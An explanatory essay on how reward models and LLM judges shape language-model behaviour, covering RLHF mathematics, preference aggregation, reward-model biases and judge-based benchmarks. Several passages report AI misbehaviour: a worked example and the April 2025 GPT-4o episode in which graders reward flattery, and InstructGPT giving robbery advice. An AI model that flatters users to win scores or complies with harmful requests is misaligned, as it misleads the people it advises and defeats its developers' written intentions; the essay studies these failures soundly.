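# Reward models and LLM judges as de facto specifications of alignment

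## How can a grader become the specification?

A large language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. It first learns to predict text from the internet and other collections, after which it will continue a question as readily as answer it. Developers turn it into an assistant in a later stage called post-training. Much of post-training consists of having the model write answers, scoring them (mostly with other models), and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

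The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. The policy is the language model whose answers are scored, in training or in evaluation. The reward is the number an answer earns in training. A reward model produces that number, and developers train it on preference data, records of which of two answers a person or a model preferred. An LLM judge is a language model instructed or further trained to score an answer or choose between two. "Grader" covers both where the difference does not matter.

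Developers also describe in writing how their models should behave. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. A written specification can conflict with the grader's scores. If the model's behaviour then follows the scores, the grader has become the de facto specification.

### What developers want, write and reward

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) credits Ortega and Maini (2018), of DeepMind, with separating the ideal specification (what the designer intended) from the design specification (what the designer implements). *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the full scheme as wishes (the ideal specification), blueprint (the design specification) and behaviour (the objective that best describes what the finished system does).

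In both papers the blueprint is something a machine can run. Shah and colleagues equate it with the scoring function, while Kenton and colleagues also include the training environment and the learning algorithm. A document such as the Model Spec is neither wish nor blueprint, because it is more definite than a wish, but no algorithm can compute a reward from it until a person or model applies it to particular answers. For language models it is therefore useful to distinguish the intention, the text, the score and the behaviour. A developer may intend honest advice, write that the model must not flatter, reward whichever answers raters liked, and end up with a model that flatters. Kenton and colleagues describe this mistake with an old phrase about organisations, "rewarding A, while hoping for B".

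### The grader as reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the standard method, RLHF, into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer users' questions. They then collect preference data and train a reward model on it. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm shifts the policy towards the answers that scored well.

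The developer's own words enter this process early and indirectly. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers write guidelines, crowdworkers interpret them while choosing between answers, and the reward model learns from the choices. The reward model's output is only a number. Anything in the guidelines that did not affect the crowdworkers' choices, or that the reward model failed to learn from those choices, has no further influence through this channel.

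Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if training only maximised reward, the best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. In practice, this collapse makes the writing less fluent, less varied and more repetitive. Developers therefore commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model (here, the policy before reward training began), which limits how strongly the reward acts on the policy.

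The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its base probability, averaged over the answers the new policy gives. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours answers that the base model rarely gave. The penalty preserves fluency and limits damage from a faulty grader. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model was trained, because high scores outside that region may only reflect the reward model's errors.

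With b for the weight of the penalty, training tries to maximise:

average reward − b × KL(new policy, base model)

This problem has an exact solution. A reward r equals b times the logarithm of exp(r / b), so the reward and the penalty can merge into one logarithm. The objective then becomes a constant minus b times the KL divergence between the policy and one particular distribution, a derivation that *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) writes out line by line. A KL divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions match. The best policy is therefore that distribution:

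new probability of an answer = base probability × exp(reward / b) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan and only two answers are possible. The base model gives a candid answer with probability 0.8 and a flattering one with probability 0.2, and the grader scores the flattering one 2 points higher. Any amount that both scores share cancels when the weights are divided by Z, so the candid answer can count as 0 and the flattering one as 2. At b = 1, the candid answer keeps its weight of 0.8, while the flattering answer's weight becomes 0.2 × e², or about 1.48. The probability of flattery is then 1.48 / 2.28, or about 0.65. At b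 = 0.5, the multiplier rises to e⁴, or about 54.6, and the probability of flattery rises to about 0.93. The two answers are equally likely at b ≈ 1.44, and with any weaker penalty (a smaller b) the flattering answer is more likely.

Suppose the developer's written specification forbids flattery. No term in the formula represents that text, so it can affect the outcome only if it has already changed the base model, the reward or b, for instance through better instructions to the raters. Korbak and colleagues describe the target distribution as one "specifying the desired behaviour" of the model, and in this mathematical sense the grader's scores are already part of a specification.

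The scores are only part of the specification, though. An answer to which the base model gives zero probability stays at zero whatever its score, so the grader only selects among answers the base model might have written. The size of the gaps between scores also matters, not just the ranking of the answers. Doubling every gap has the same effect as halving b, so two reward models can rank all answers identically and still produce different policies. Real training algorithms also only approximate the ideal solution, and Korbak and colleagues distinguish a target that fails to capture the preferences from a policy that fails to reach the target.

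Some methods do without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the best-known one, DPO, which trains the policy directly on preference data. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives it from the same formula, rearranged to express the reward as a function of the policy. Under DPO, whoever or whatever labelled the preference data has the influence described here.

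### The grader as evaluator

A grader can shape behaviour without supplying any reward. A developer who trains ten candidate models and keeps the one with the best benchmark score has selected for whatever the benchmark favours. Researchers in a field do the same when they adopt the training method with the highest win rate, which is the share of comparisons a policy wins against a fixed baseline model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks a new ChatGPT model goes through before release: evaluations on stored datasets, hands-on testing by staff, safety evaluations, and trials with a small number of users. It describes the dataset evaluations as "a proxy for how useful our model is for our users". People make some of these judgements, so graders share the job of evaluating models with people more than they share the job of supplying reward.

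Reward models and evaluation metrics perform almost the same task. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that both score the quality of generated text, reward models to improve a model and metrics to monitor it. He also measured how often the two fields cite each other, using a sample of up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025. Citations from one field to the other made up fewer than 10% of all citations, while almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers were to work in their own field. He assigned papers to fields by keywords such as "reward" and "metric" in titles and abstracts, which is crude, but the pattern was stable from year to year.

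The separation causes practical problems. One benchmark tests whether reward models can identify which of two translations human raters scored higher. Its creators concluded from the hard cases that graders needed more sophisticated mechanisms, but they had not tried any existing machine translation metrics. Gehrmann ran one, CometKiwi, which was three years old and had 550 million parameters. On hard English-to-Chinese cases it scored 86, against 80 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. It did clearly worse than GPT-4o on translation into English, so it isn't a general replacement, but the experiment shows that a tool from one field can do the other field's job.

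Sometimes the same grader supplies the training reward and scores the benchmark. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models adapt their behaviour, GPT-4o grades answers to SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions. The same version of GPT-4o, with the same template, also sets the reward during training on factual questions, giving 1 for an answer it marks correct and 0 for any other. The paper warns that a weaker judge may pass long but incorrect answers and so mislead the training. Such an error would raise both the reward and the benchmark score, and only a different check would expose it. The study includes one, a second benchmark judged by a Gemini model.

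Gehrmann opposes merging the two fields for a related reason. He cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He recommends that the fields share methods but keep their instruments separate. If training and evaluation use the same grader, or graders with the same faults, evaluation can no longer reveal errors from training.

### The thesis and the proxy view

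A grader is the de facto specification of a policy, over some range of prompts, if two conditions hold. First, where the grader's ranking of answers departs from the written specification, the policy's behaviour follows the grader's ranking. Second, the departure persists because nobody notices it or nobody acts on it. This is a causal claim, and it can hold to a greater or lesser degree. It does not imply that developers endorse the grader's standard, or that they should.

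The restriction to a range of prompts matters because a score can also leave behaviour undetermined. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do this by following an expert partner. When the researchers paired it with a partner that took a wrong order, it kept following and was penalised repeatedly. The reward had been correct throughout, but during training, following the partner had scored as well as visiting the spheres in order. Their example from language models is harder to classify. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. Perhaps its training had contained few harmful requests, so the scores didn't determine how it should respond to them. But OpenAI had also told its raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so the scores may have rewarded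 this sort of answer.

Opponents of the thesis hold that a grader is only a proxy. Lambert calls the reward signal in RLHF "at best a proxy objective". *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) formalises this idea with the example of an engineer who wants a robot to reach a pot of gold and to prefer dirt paths. She forgets to mention lava, and a robot that maximises her reward function drives into it. The paper proposes that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence about the true one and stay uncertain where the engineer had not tested it. Human designers already work somewhat like this. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says they normally write a reward, train on it, check whether the behaviour is as expected, revise the reward and repeat. If developers discard a grader whenever they dislike what it produces, their own judgement is the specification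 and the grader is a tool for applying it.

The proxy view is right that nobody could call a score mistaken without some other standard. But a mistaken point of reward affects an optimiser in the same way as a deserved one, as the formula above shows, which is why the robot needed a new design. Someone outside the training run has to notice the fault and have the authority to correct it. The two positions therefore differ on an empirical question, namely how often developers catch such faults and what they rely on to catch them. If they rely mainly on further graders, overruling one grader only transfers its authority to another.

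A good way to test the grader's influence is to change the grader while keeping the written specification fixed. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *From Constitutions to Control*. They turned Anthropic's constitution into a list of 329 grading criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. The reward was a weighted sum of the scores on these criteria. They then changed selected weights, kept the prompts, candidate answers and training procedure the same, and trained three open models of 12 to 20 billion parameters on the highest-scoring answers. More weight on conservative argument and less on liberal argument moved all three models to the right, even on political topics absent from the training. More weight on fulfilling requests made the models more helpful and also more harmful.

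All those rewards drew on items from one constitution, so the same text allowed noticeably different models. Gaebler and colleagues write that even detailed instructions "typically leave considerable latitude" in how to balance competing considerations. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which both human and model annotators kept significant discretion under a detailed specification. The experiment also partly supports the proxy view, since researchers who can inspect and reset the weights are well placed to overrule the result. It relied on an LLM judge to measure the political shift.

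Christian and colleagues compared ten open reward models and found large differences between models trained on similar objectives. These differences would disappear before release if developers adjusted every grader until its results matched their written specification. Otherwise, developers who choose a reward model are also choosing a standard, even if they don't intend to.

The thesis would be stronger if there were cases in which a developer rewrote its specification but left the graders alone and the model's behaviour did not change, or in which a known conflict with the text persisted through several releases. Cases in which staff rejected a high-scoring model after comparing its answers with the text would favour the proxy view. Real episodes can support both views. Good evaluation results helped a flattering update to GPT-4o pass review in April 2025, but OpenAI withdrew it within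 days.

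## What does a reward model learn from preferences?

A reward model usually starts out as an ordinary language model. Developers replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, or score, then train the network so that its scores fit a record of raters' choices between answers as closely as possible. Raters pick one of two answers rather than scoring them, so the developer needs an assumption about how choices relate to scores.

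### From choices to scores

The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on ranking things by paired comparison. Every answer has a score, and the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on the two scores. With r for the reward, Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, writes it as:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) turns this into the logistic function of the reward difference:

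P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores one point higher than the other wins 73% of comparisons, and one that scores three points higher wins 95%. Only the gap between the two scores matters, as in policy training.

For each recorded choice, the training program computes the probability of that choice from the current scores. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. If A scores two points higher than B, the loss is about 0.13 when the rater picked A and about 2.13 when the rater picked B. An optimisation algorithm then changes the network's weights to lower the total loss over all recorded choices.

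The result is easy to work out for a single pair that many raters have compared. Let p be the share who picked A, and P the probability that the model gives to A. The average loss is:

−p × log(P) − (1 − p) × log(1 − P)

The slope of this loss with respect to the reward difference is P − p, so the loss is lowest when P equals p. The best reward difference is therefore log(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of the vote. In real datasets, most pairs get only one or a few ratings, so the network has to generalise from similar pairs.

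*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes what must be true of raters for the formula to hold. Each rater adds a personal bias to the value of each answer and picks the answer with the higher total. The difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with somewhat heavy tails, and is independent from one comparison to the next. The paper notes that these assumptions conflict when there are three answers, because the bias difference between the first and third must equal the sum of the other two differences, and a sum of independent logistic variables isn't logistic. A more practical problem is that real people's biases aren't independent, because groups of people share similar tastes.

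### What a single number hides

Suppose 60% of raters favour answer A and pick it 90% of the time, while the other 40% favour B just as strongly. A wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 of the comparisons, so the fitted reward difference is log(0.58 / 0.42), or about 0.32. The difference would be the same if every rater only slightly preferred A and picked it 58% of the time. Yet getting A would bother a large minority of the first population and hardly anyone in the second. The reward model cannot distinguish the two populations because the training data pool the choices without the raters' identities.

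The 0.32 is also not the average of the two groups' reward differences. Fitting each group separately would give differences of log 9, about 2.20, in opposite directions, and their average weighted by group size is 0.44. The pooled fit gives a smaller number because it combines the votes before taking the logarithm, which reduces the effect of strong preferences.

After policy training, a model can write A almost every time even if only a modest majority preferred it. Suppose the base model is equally likely to write A or B. Under the formula from the previous section, with a penalty weight of b = 1, the policy writes A 58% of the time, which happens to match the vote. At b = 0.1, A is about 25 times as likely as B, so the policy writes A 96% of the time.

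Real raters disagree often enough for this to matter. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes in two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, each with at least 10,000 pairs and several raters per pair. Excluding pairs on which every preference was slight or a tie, they found that raters disagreed about the better answer in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They sorted samples of these disagreements by cause. Errors in an answer contributed to 14% of cases in one dataset and 24% in the other. Differences over how much detail to give contributed to 38% and 44%, and many other cases came from prompts that allowed two sensible readings. The standard method treats the minority vote as noise, which is wrong for most of these disagreements.

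Reward models scored one answer above the other almost as decisively when raters were divided as when they agreed. Zhang and colleagues trained one model to predict HelpSteer2's pooled helpfulness ratings, which run from 1 to 5. The gap between its scores for the two answers was 1.57 points where raters agreed, and 1.34 points where each answer had raters who significantly preferred it. They also tested a strong open Bradley–Terry model from the developer Skywork on MultiPref. This model gave the answer it scored higher an average winning probability of 0.76 where most raters had called the pair a tie, and 0.84 where raters agreed on a winner. Training on every individual vote instead of the majority verdict lowered confidence generally but did not help models distinguish divided pairs from agreed ones. Models that output a distribution of rewards for each answer distinguished them better.

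### Hidden context and the Borda count

The rater's identity is one example of what *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls hidden context, meaning anything that affects the choice but is not given to the reward model. Other examples are the rater's mood and the instructions the rater followed. The paper's main example is a chatbot that advises American high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students, so the reward model learns to give lower scores to answers that mention it.

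Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain twenty. The average benefit is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units per user. An answer that mentions the grant still loses 80% of comparisons, because each comparison records which answer a user preferred but not by how much.

With more than two answers, the result is less like a majority vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by how often they beat the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function that can take any shape. At the lowest loss, an answer's predicted wins, summed over all its rivals, match its wins in the data, apart from a small correction that keeps the rewards finite. Because this predicted sum rises with the answer's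 reward, an answer with more average wins has a higher reward.

Consider three answers, with 60% of raters ranking them A, B, C and 40% ranking them B, C, A. A beats each rival in 60% of comparisons, so its average win rate is 0.6. B loses to A but beats C every time, so its average is (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7. B gets the highest reward even though most raters prefer A. If raters had never seen the weak answer C, A would have come first. The answer the policy learns to give can therefore depend on which candidates the developer asks raters to compare, a choice that a written specification is unlikely to mention.

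The Borda count also rewards tactical voting. If A's supporters pretended to rank C above B, B's average would fall to 0.4 and A would win with 0.6. Crowdworkers may not do this, though, because they seldom have a stake in the finished model.

A better fitting method can't fully fix this. Another theorem in the same paper shows that developers cannot always tell from comparisons alone which answer has the highest average benefit, however many they collect. In milder cases, such as when hidden context adds the same sort of random variation to every answer, the learned ranking does match the ranking by average benefit. Underweighting strong preferences also isn't always bad, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

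Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theory on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations from Anthropic. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. A standard reward model gets no label for which criterion the rater used. The researchers trained one model on each half and one on both, then gave them pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to trick a chatbot into causing harm. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of pairs, the harmlessness model in 3.7%, and the combined model in 25.1%. A developer who wanted harmlessness to override helpfulness in such cases would not get that by pooling the data.

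Their alternative learns a range of possible rewards for each answer. A cautious developer can then score each answer by the low end of its range, which penalises answers that are good by one standard and bad by another. In the better of two versions, this cut the rate of harmful preferences from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing accuracy in judging helpfulness. Pooling is therefore a choice, and developers could aggregate preferences differently if they realised they were aggregating them.

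### When the reward model departs from its data

A reward model may also score the rejected response above the chosen one on pairs it was trained on. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied this with the same Anthropic dataset of about 160,800 pairs and two reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. One model was trained on three other datasets and the second on those three plus Anthropic's, so comparing them isolates the effect of the Anthropic data.

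Revel and colleagues first examined what the rewards responded to. They had GPT-4-turbo label every dialogue for 19 features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, eloquence and positive sentiment, and then regressed the rewards on these labels, comparing only answers to the same prompt. They call the number of points a feature adds to the reward, other features being equal, its "feature imprint". The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the first model and 2.09 in the second, whose rewards ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence, which nobody had asked raters to reward, fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Broadly, then, the second model had learned what Anthropic's raters were supposed to teach it.

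The match on individual pairs was looser. "Alignment resistance" is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the answer that raters rejected higher. It was 43% before training on the Anthropic data and 26% after. In 8% of all pairs, the model agreed with the raters before this training but not after.

The 26% is not all failure, because even a good reward model disagrees with some of the recorded choices. In the population split 60 to 40 above, the best possible model disagrees with 42% of them, and a model that matched every choice would have memorised chance variation. Many of Anthropic's pairs are also close calls. GPT-4-turbo's judgments showed no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two answers in 73% of the pairs.

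Noise doesn't explain everything, though. Where GPT-4-turbo had a preference, it agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs that both reward models got right, but in only 34% of those that both got wrong. In the pairs they got wrong, then, it usually sided with the reward models against the raters, although it had been trained separately. Revel and colleagues suggest that the models share some notion of helpfulness and harmlessness from their earlier training, but the researchers could not check this without the pretraining data. They also warn that labels from a language model may be unstable. The reward models are tiny by current standards, at 435 million parameters, and a larger model might follow its data more closely.

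### A score for every word

Comparing a reward model with its preference data will not reveal everything it rewards if some of that comes from elsewhere. Christian and colleagues instead examined the ten open reward models mentioned in the previous section with a method they call exhaustive token search. They used the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and computed the reward for every token (a word or piece of a word) in each model's vocabulary as the answer. Models built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000. Because the method scores every token instead of a sample, it is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers.

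Two models from the same developer gave very different lists. The Gemma-based model ranked forms of "love", "wonder" and "hope" highest, along with "sonder", the realisation that strangers have lives as vivid as one's own. The Llama-based model ranked "freedom" first and also scored "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma-based model ranked slurs and words for violence lowest. The lowest entries for the Llama-based model were mostly fragments of computer code, which suggests that its training had taught it more about unhelpful answers than about harmful ones.

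Christian and colleagues used 1.8 million comparisons of more than 7,000 items from EloEverything as a human baseline. On this website, people choose which of two things from Wikipedia they rank higher. On average, two reward models put roughly 78% of item pairs in the same order, and a reward model agreed with the human ranking on roughly 65%, where chance would give 50%. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and another ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first. The site's users are volunteers and probably unrepresentative, but that cannot explain why the models differ from one another.

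Rewards varied more among positive words than among negative ones when the prompt asked for the best thing ever, and more among negative words when it asked for the worst, though the second pattern was less consistent across models. Some tokens scored well under both prompts and many scored badly under both, so the ranking for "worst" was not simply the reverse of the ranking for "best". Christian and colleagues compare this with framing effects in people, who attend to merits when choosing an option and to faults when rejecting one. They point out that developers ask raters which answer is better and hardly ever which is worse, and that this may leave reward models less able to tell bad answers from terrible ones. Consistent with this, the models agreed with people less about the order of the bottom hundred items on EloEverything than about the order of the top hundred.

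The most troubling results concern words for groups of people. "Homosexuals" was among the lowest-scoring tokens of the Llama-based model described above. EloEverything's users ranked "Black people" at about 203, while the reward models gave it an average rank of 6,591. In a search over answers of two or three tokens, "Jews" was among the lowest-scoring answers to both the question about the greatest thing and the question about the worst thing. This last result suggests a penalty on the word more than a low score for the group. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear mostly in the rejected, unsafe examples of harmlessness data, so the reward model learns to penalise the words themselves, but they did not trace the effect to particular training examples. A developer would probably not write such a rule down, and a specification against prejudice would forbid it.

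### Values from the base model

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" extends beyond one developer's pair of models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) extended the search to 54 versions of the question, half positive and half negative. They scored words from a list that psychologists had sorted into agency (success, skill, freedom) and communion (love, family, friendship). On positive questions, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. On negative questions, the pattern reversed.

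The group averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which is conventionally a small-to-medium effect, and the two groups overlap a good deal. Even in the Llama-based models, communion words filled an average of 3.67 of the top ten places and agency words 2.33, compared with 5 and 0 in the Gemma-based models. "Freedom" for Llama and "love" for Gemma therefore describe relative emphasis.

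The same agency and communion pattern was present before reward-model training. Christian and colleagues measured the probability that a small Llama model and a small Gemma model assigned to each word as an answer, and found the pattern in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions.

They also rearranged the formula for the best policy to solve for the reward, which equals b × log(new probability / base probability) plus a constant. Given any two language models as "new" and "base", the formula gives the reward that would have turned the base model into the new one. They weighted the results to keep out junk words that neither model would ever write. With Gemma as the base and Llama as the new model, "Freedom" had the highest reward and "Love" had the lowest, apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models that they tried, and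 the gap mostly grew with model size.

These comparisons don't show whether preference training removes the difference, so Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference data and settings for both. On Skywork's set of about 77,000 choices, the gap between the two narrowed early, stabilised about a third of the way through training, and did not close. They repeated the experiment with subsets of a different collection, from 13,000 to 106,000 choices. The source of the data had little effect, but the amount mattered, and about 100,000 choices or more seemed necessary to bring the two models together on agency and communion.

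There were exceptions even at that scale. Reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's, and 100,000 choices did not close their gap with either of the others. Two models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 choices. That team had used a method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, which may have preserved its leanings too. The experiments may also overstate how persistent the difference is, because Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Retraining the whole network might erase more of it.

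When a developer builds the policy and the reward model from the same model family, the base model influences the policy in two ways that bypass both the raters and the written specification. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the base model, and the reward model shares some of the base model's leanings.

### Whose opinions fit best

Single words reveal little about whose views a reward model resembles. Elle compared seven open reward models with survey data, chiefly OpinionQA, which has 493 questions from American opinion polls and answers from 60 demographic groups. Each model scored every answer option. Elle exponentiated the scores and rescaled them to sum to one, which gives a distribution over the options, as if the model were a population of respondents. Elle then measured how far it was from the distribution of each group's answers.

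Overall fit depended mainly on the model. On a second dataset of 27,172 conversations, the models' fit with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. The ranking of groups by fit was more consistent across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, while some religious groups and people with strong political views were among the worst matches.

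That order could partly reflect reward models barely distinguishing between the options, rather than any agreement with Southerners. A model that does this produces a nearly flat distribution, which lies closest to whichever group is most evenly divided. This would also explain the poor fit with people at the political extremes.

Elle tried telling reward models whom to represent by putting descriptions of a person before the questions, in three formats, but most models matched the target group better without the descriptions. On tests for stereotypes, the models varied so much that a good result on one test did not guarantee a good result on another. UltraRM was among the most accurate on a test where the right answer is often that there isn't enough information to tell, but on another test it consistently scored stereotyped sentences above their opposites. Developers therefore cannot assume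 that a reward model with a respectable benchmark score is neutral among groups, or that a prompt will make it neutral.

### Long answers and closed models

People rarely ask a chatbot for one word, and a search over single tokens cannot show whether a reward model scores a correct but blunt paragraph above a pleasant but wrong one, or whether it favours length and flattery. Christian and colleagues also searched for longer high-scoring answers, using an algorithm that swaps one token at a time. It found strings of warm words, stray punctuation and emoji, often ungrammatical, that scored far above any single word. The base model gives such strings almost no probability, so a policy would seldom write them.

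Other methods analyze whole answers. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) splits a reward model's internal activity into many separate features and collects the texts that activate each one. One feature responds to structured calculation and programming, and another to privacy, respect and responsible communication. GPT-4o wrote these descriptions, so their accuracy depends on how well it interpreted the texts. Regression on labelled features, as in *SEAL*, also handles full dialogues, but it can only detect features the researchers chose to label.

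All of this work relies on reward models that anyone can download. Christian and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no major laboratory had released one, a slight overstatement, since Zhang and colleagues had already tested a 70-billion-parameter reward model from the chip maker NVIDIA. None of these studies examined the reward models behind ChatGPT or Claude, and the open results are hard to extrapolate to them. More preference data narrowed the gap between the Llama- and Gemma-based reward models, while the gap between the base models widened with size. The leading laboratories probably have more data and bigger models than any of these teams, and outsiders cannot tell which effect is stronger.

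## How do MT-Bench and AlpacaEval set a standard?

MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, the best-known public benchmarks, each give a policy a fixed set of prompts and have an LLM judge assess the answers. They are easier to inspect than the reward models behind ChatGPT or Claude because their prompts, judge instructions and score calculations are all public.

### From prompts to a score

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced MT-Bench in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. It has 80 handwritten questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Every question has a follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. For each answer, GPT-4 writes a short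 explanation and gives a rating from 1 to 10. The MT-Bench score is the average of the 160 ratings.

GPT-4 sometimes accepted wrong answers to maths problems that it could solve itself. Zheng and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 solve such problems first, then gave it its own solutions as a reference for grading. In a small test, this cut the wrong answers it accepted from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20. They also built a pairwise version, in which GPT-4 compares two answers twice, with the order swapped, and an answer wins only if GPT-4 picks it both times.

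AlpacaEval uses 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early open chatbot from Stanford. In the first version, GPT-4 compared the tested model's answer with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, in random order. GPT-4's own win rate was 95.3%, which left little room for better models to score higher.

AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the judge. It replaces yes-or-no verdicts with the probability that the judge assigns to preferring the policy's answer. If that probability is 0.9 on one instruction and 0.4 on another, the win rate over the two is 65%, whereas counting wins would give 50%. The default score now also corrects for length by estimating what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long.

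Language models also helped choose the questions for Arena-Hard. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. GPT-4 Turbo checked the prompts for seven qualities, including specificity, domain knowledge and problem-solving. The team discarded prompts with fewer than six of these qualities, along with topics whose prompts had a low average, and sampled 500 prompts from the rest.

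Arena-Hard's judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, first writes its own answer to the prompt. It then compares the policy's answer with a baseline answer from an early GPT-4 on a five-point scale, once in each order. A Bradley–Terry model converts the 1,000 judgments into a win rate against the baseline.

The 2025 version, Arena-Hard v2, has 750 questions and uses o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, as the baseline, according to bzantium (2026), a programmer who added it to NVIDIA's NeMo Skills toolkit. The toolkit's default judge is also o3-mini, but LLM Stats' *Arena Hard* page lists GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as the judges. Two researchers can therefore report Arena-Hard scores that came from different judges.

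| Benchmark | Prompts | Baseline | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80, each with a follow-up | none | GPT-4 | average rating from 1 to 10 |
| AlpacaEval | 805 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | share of answers preferred |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | average probability of preference, corrected for length |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | win rate fitted to five-point verdicts |
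| Arena-Hard v2 | 750 | o3-mini | differs between users | win rate against the baseline |

### Where values enter

A benchmark can reward only the behaviour its prompts call for. None of MT-Bench's eight categories concerns harmful requests, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their paper "largely neglects safety". AlpacaEval's developers say that it does not measure the risks a model could cause. Arena-Hard's filter favours well-defined technical tasks such as game development and mathematical proofs, while a topic labelled "Flirty Texting Strategies" scored low. A policy answering such technical prompts probably seldom has to decide whether to refuse, comfort or contradict someone.

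The filter affects the results. Li and colleagues measured how closely the model ranking from each set of prompts matched Chatbot Arena's, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly. Their filtered prompts gave 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.73 for two random sets of 500 Arena prompts. However, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) report in *Style Outweighs Substance* that replacing Arena-Hard's questions with ones from non-technical forums such as AskHistorians hardly changed the ranking. The filter may therefore help mainly by removing trivial prompts like "hi" rather than by selecting particular subjects.

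The closest thing to a written specification in MT-Bench is the judge's one-paragraph prompt. It lists "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail" as factors for GPT-4 to consider, but gives no weights. The prompt therefore doesn't determine whether a short, correct answer should score higher than a detailed one that is wrong in places. The pairwise prompt includes an instruction to ignore length, even though it lists detail as a merit. The prompt for rating single answers, which produces the published score, has no warning about length. The experiment by Gaebler and colleagues showed that even a much longer list of criteria would leave the weights undetermined.

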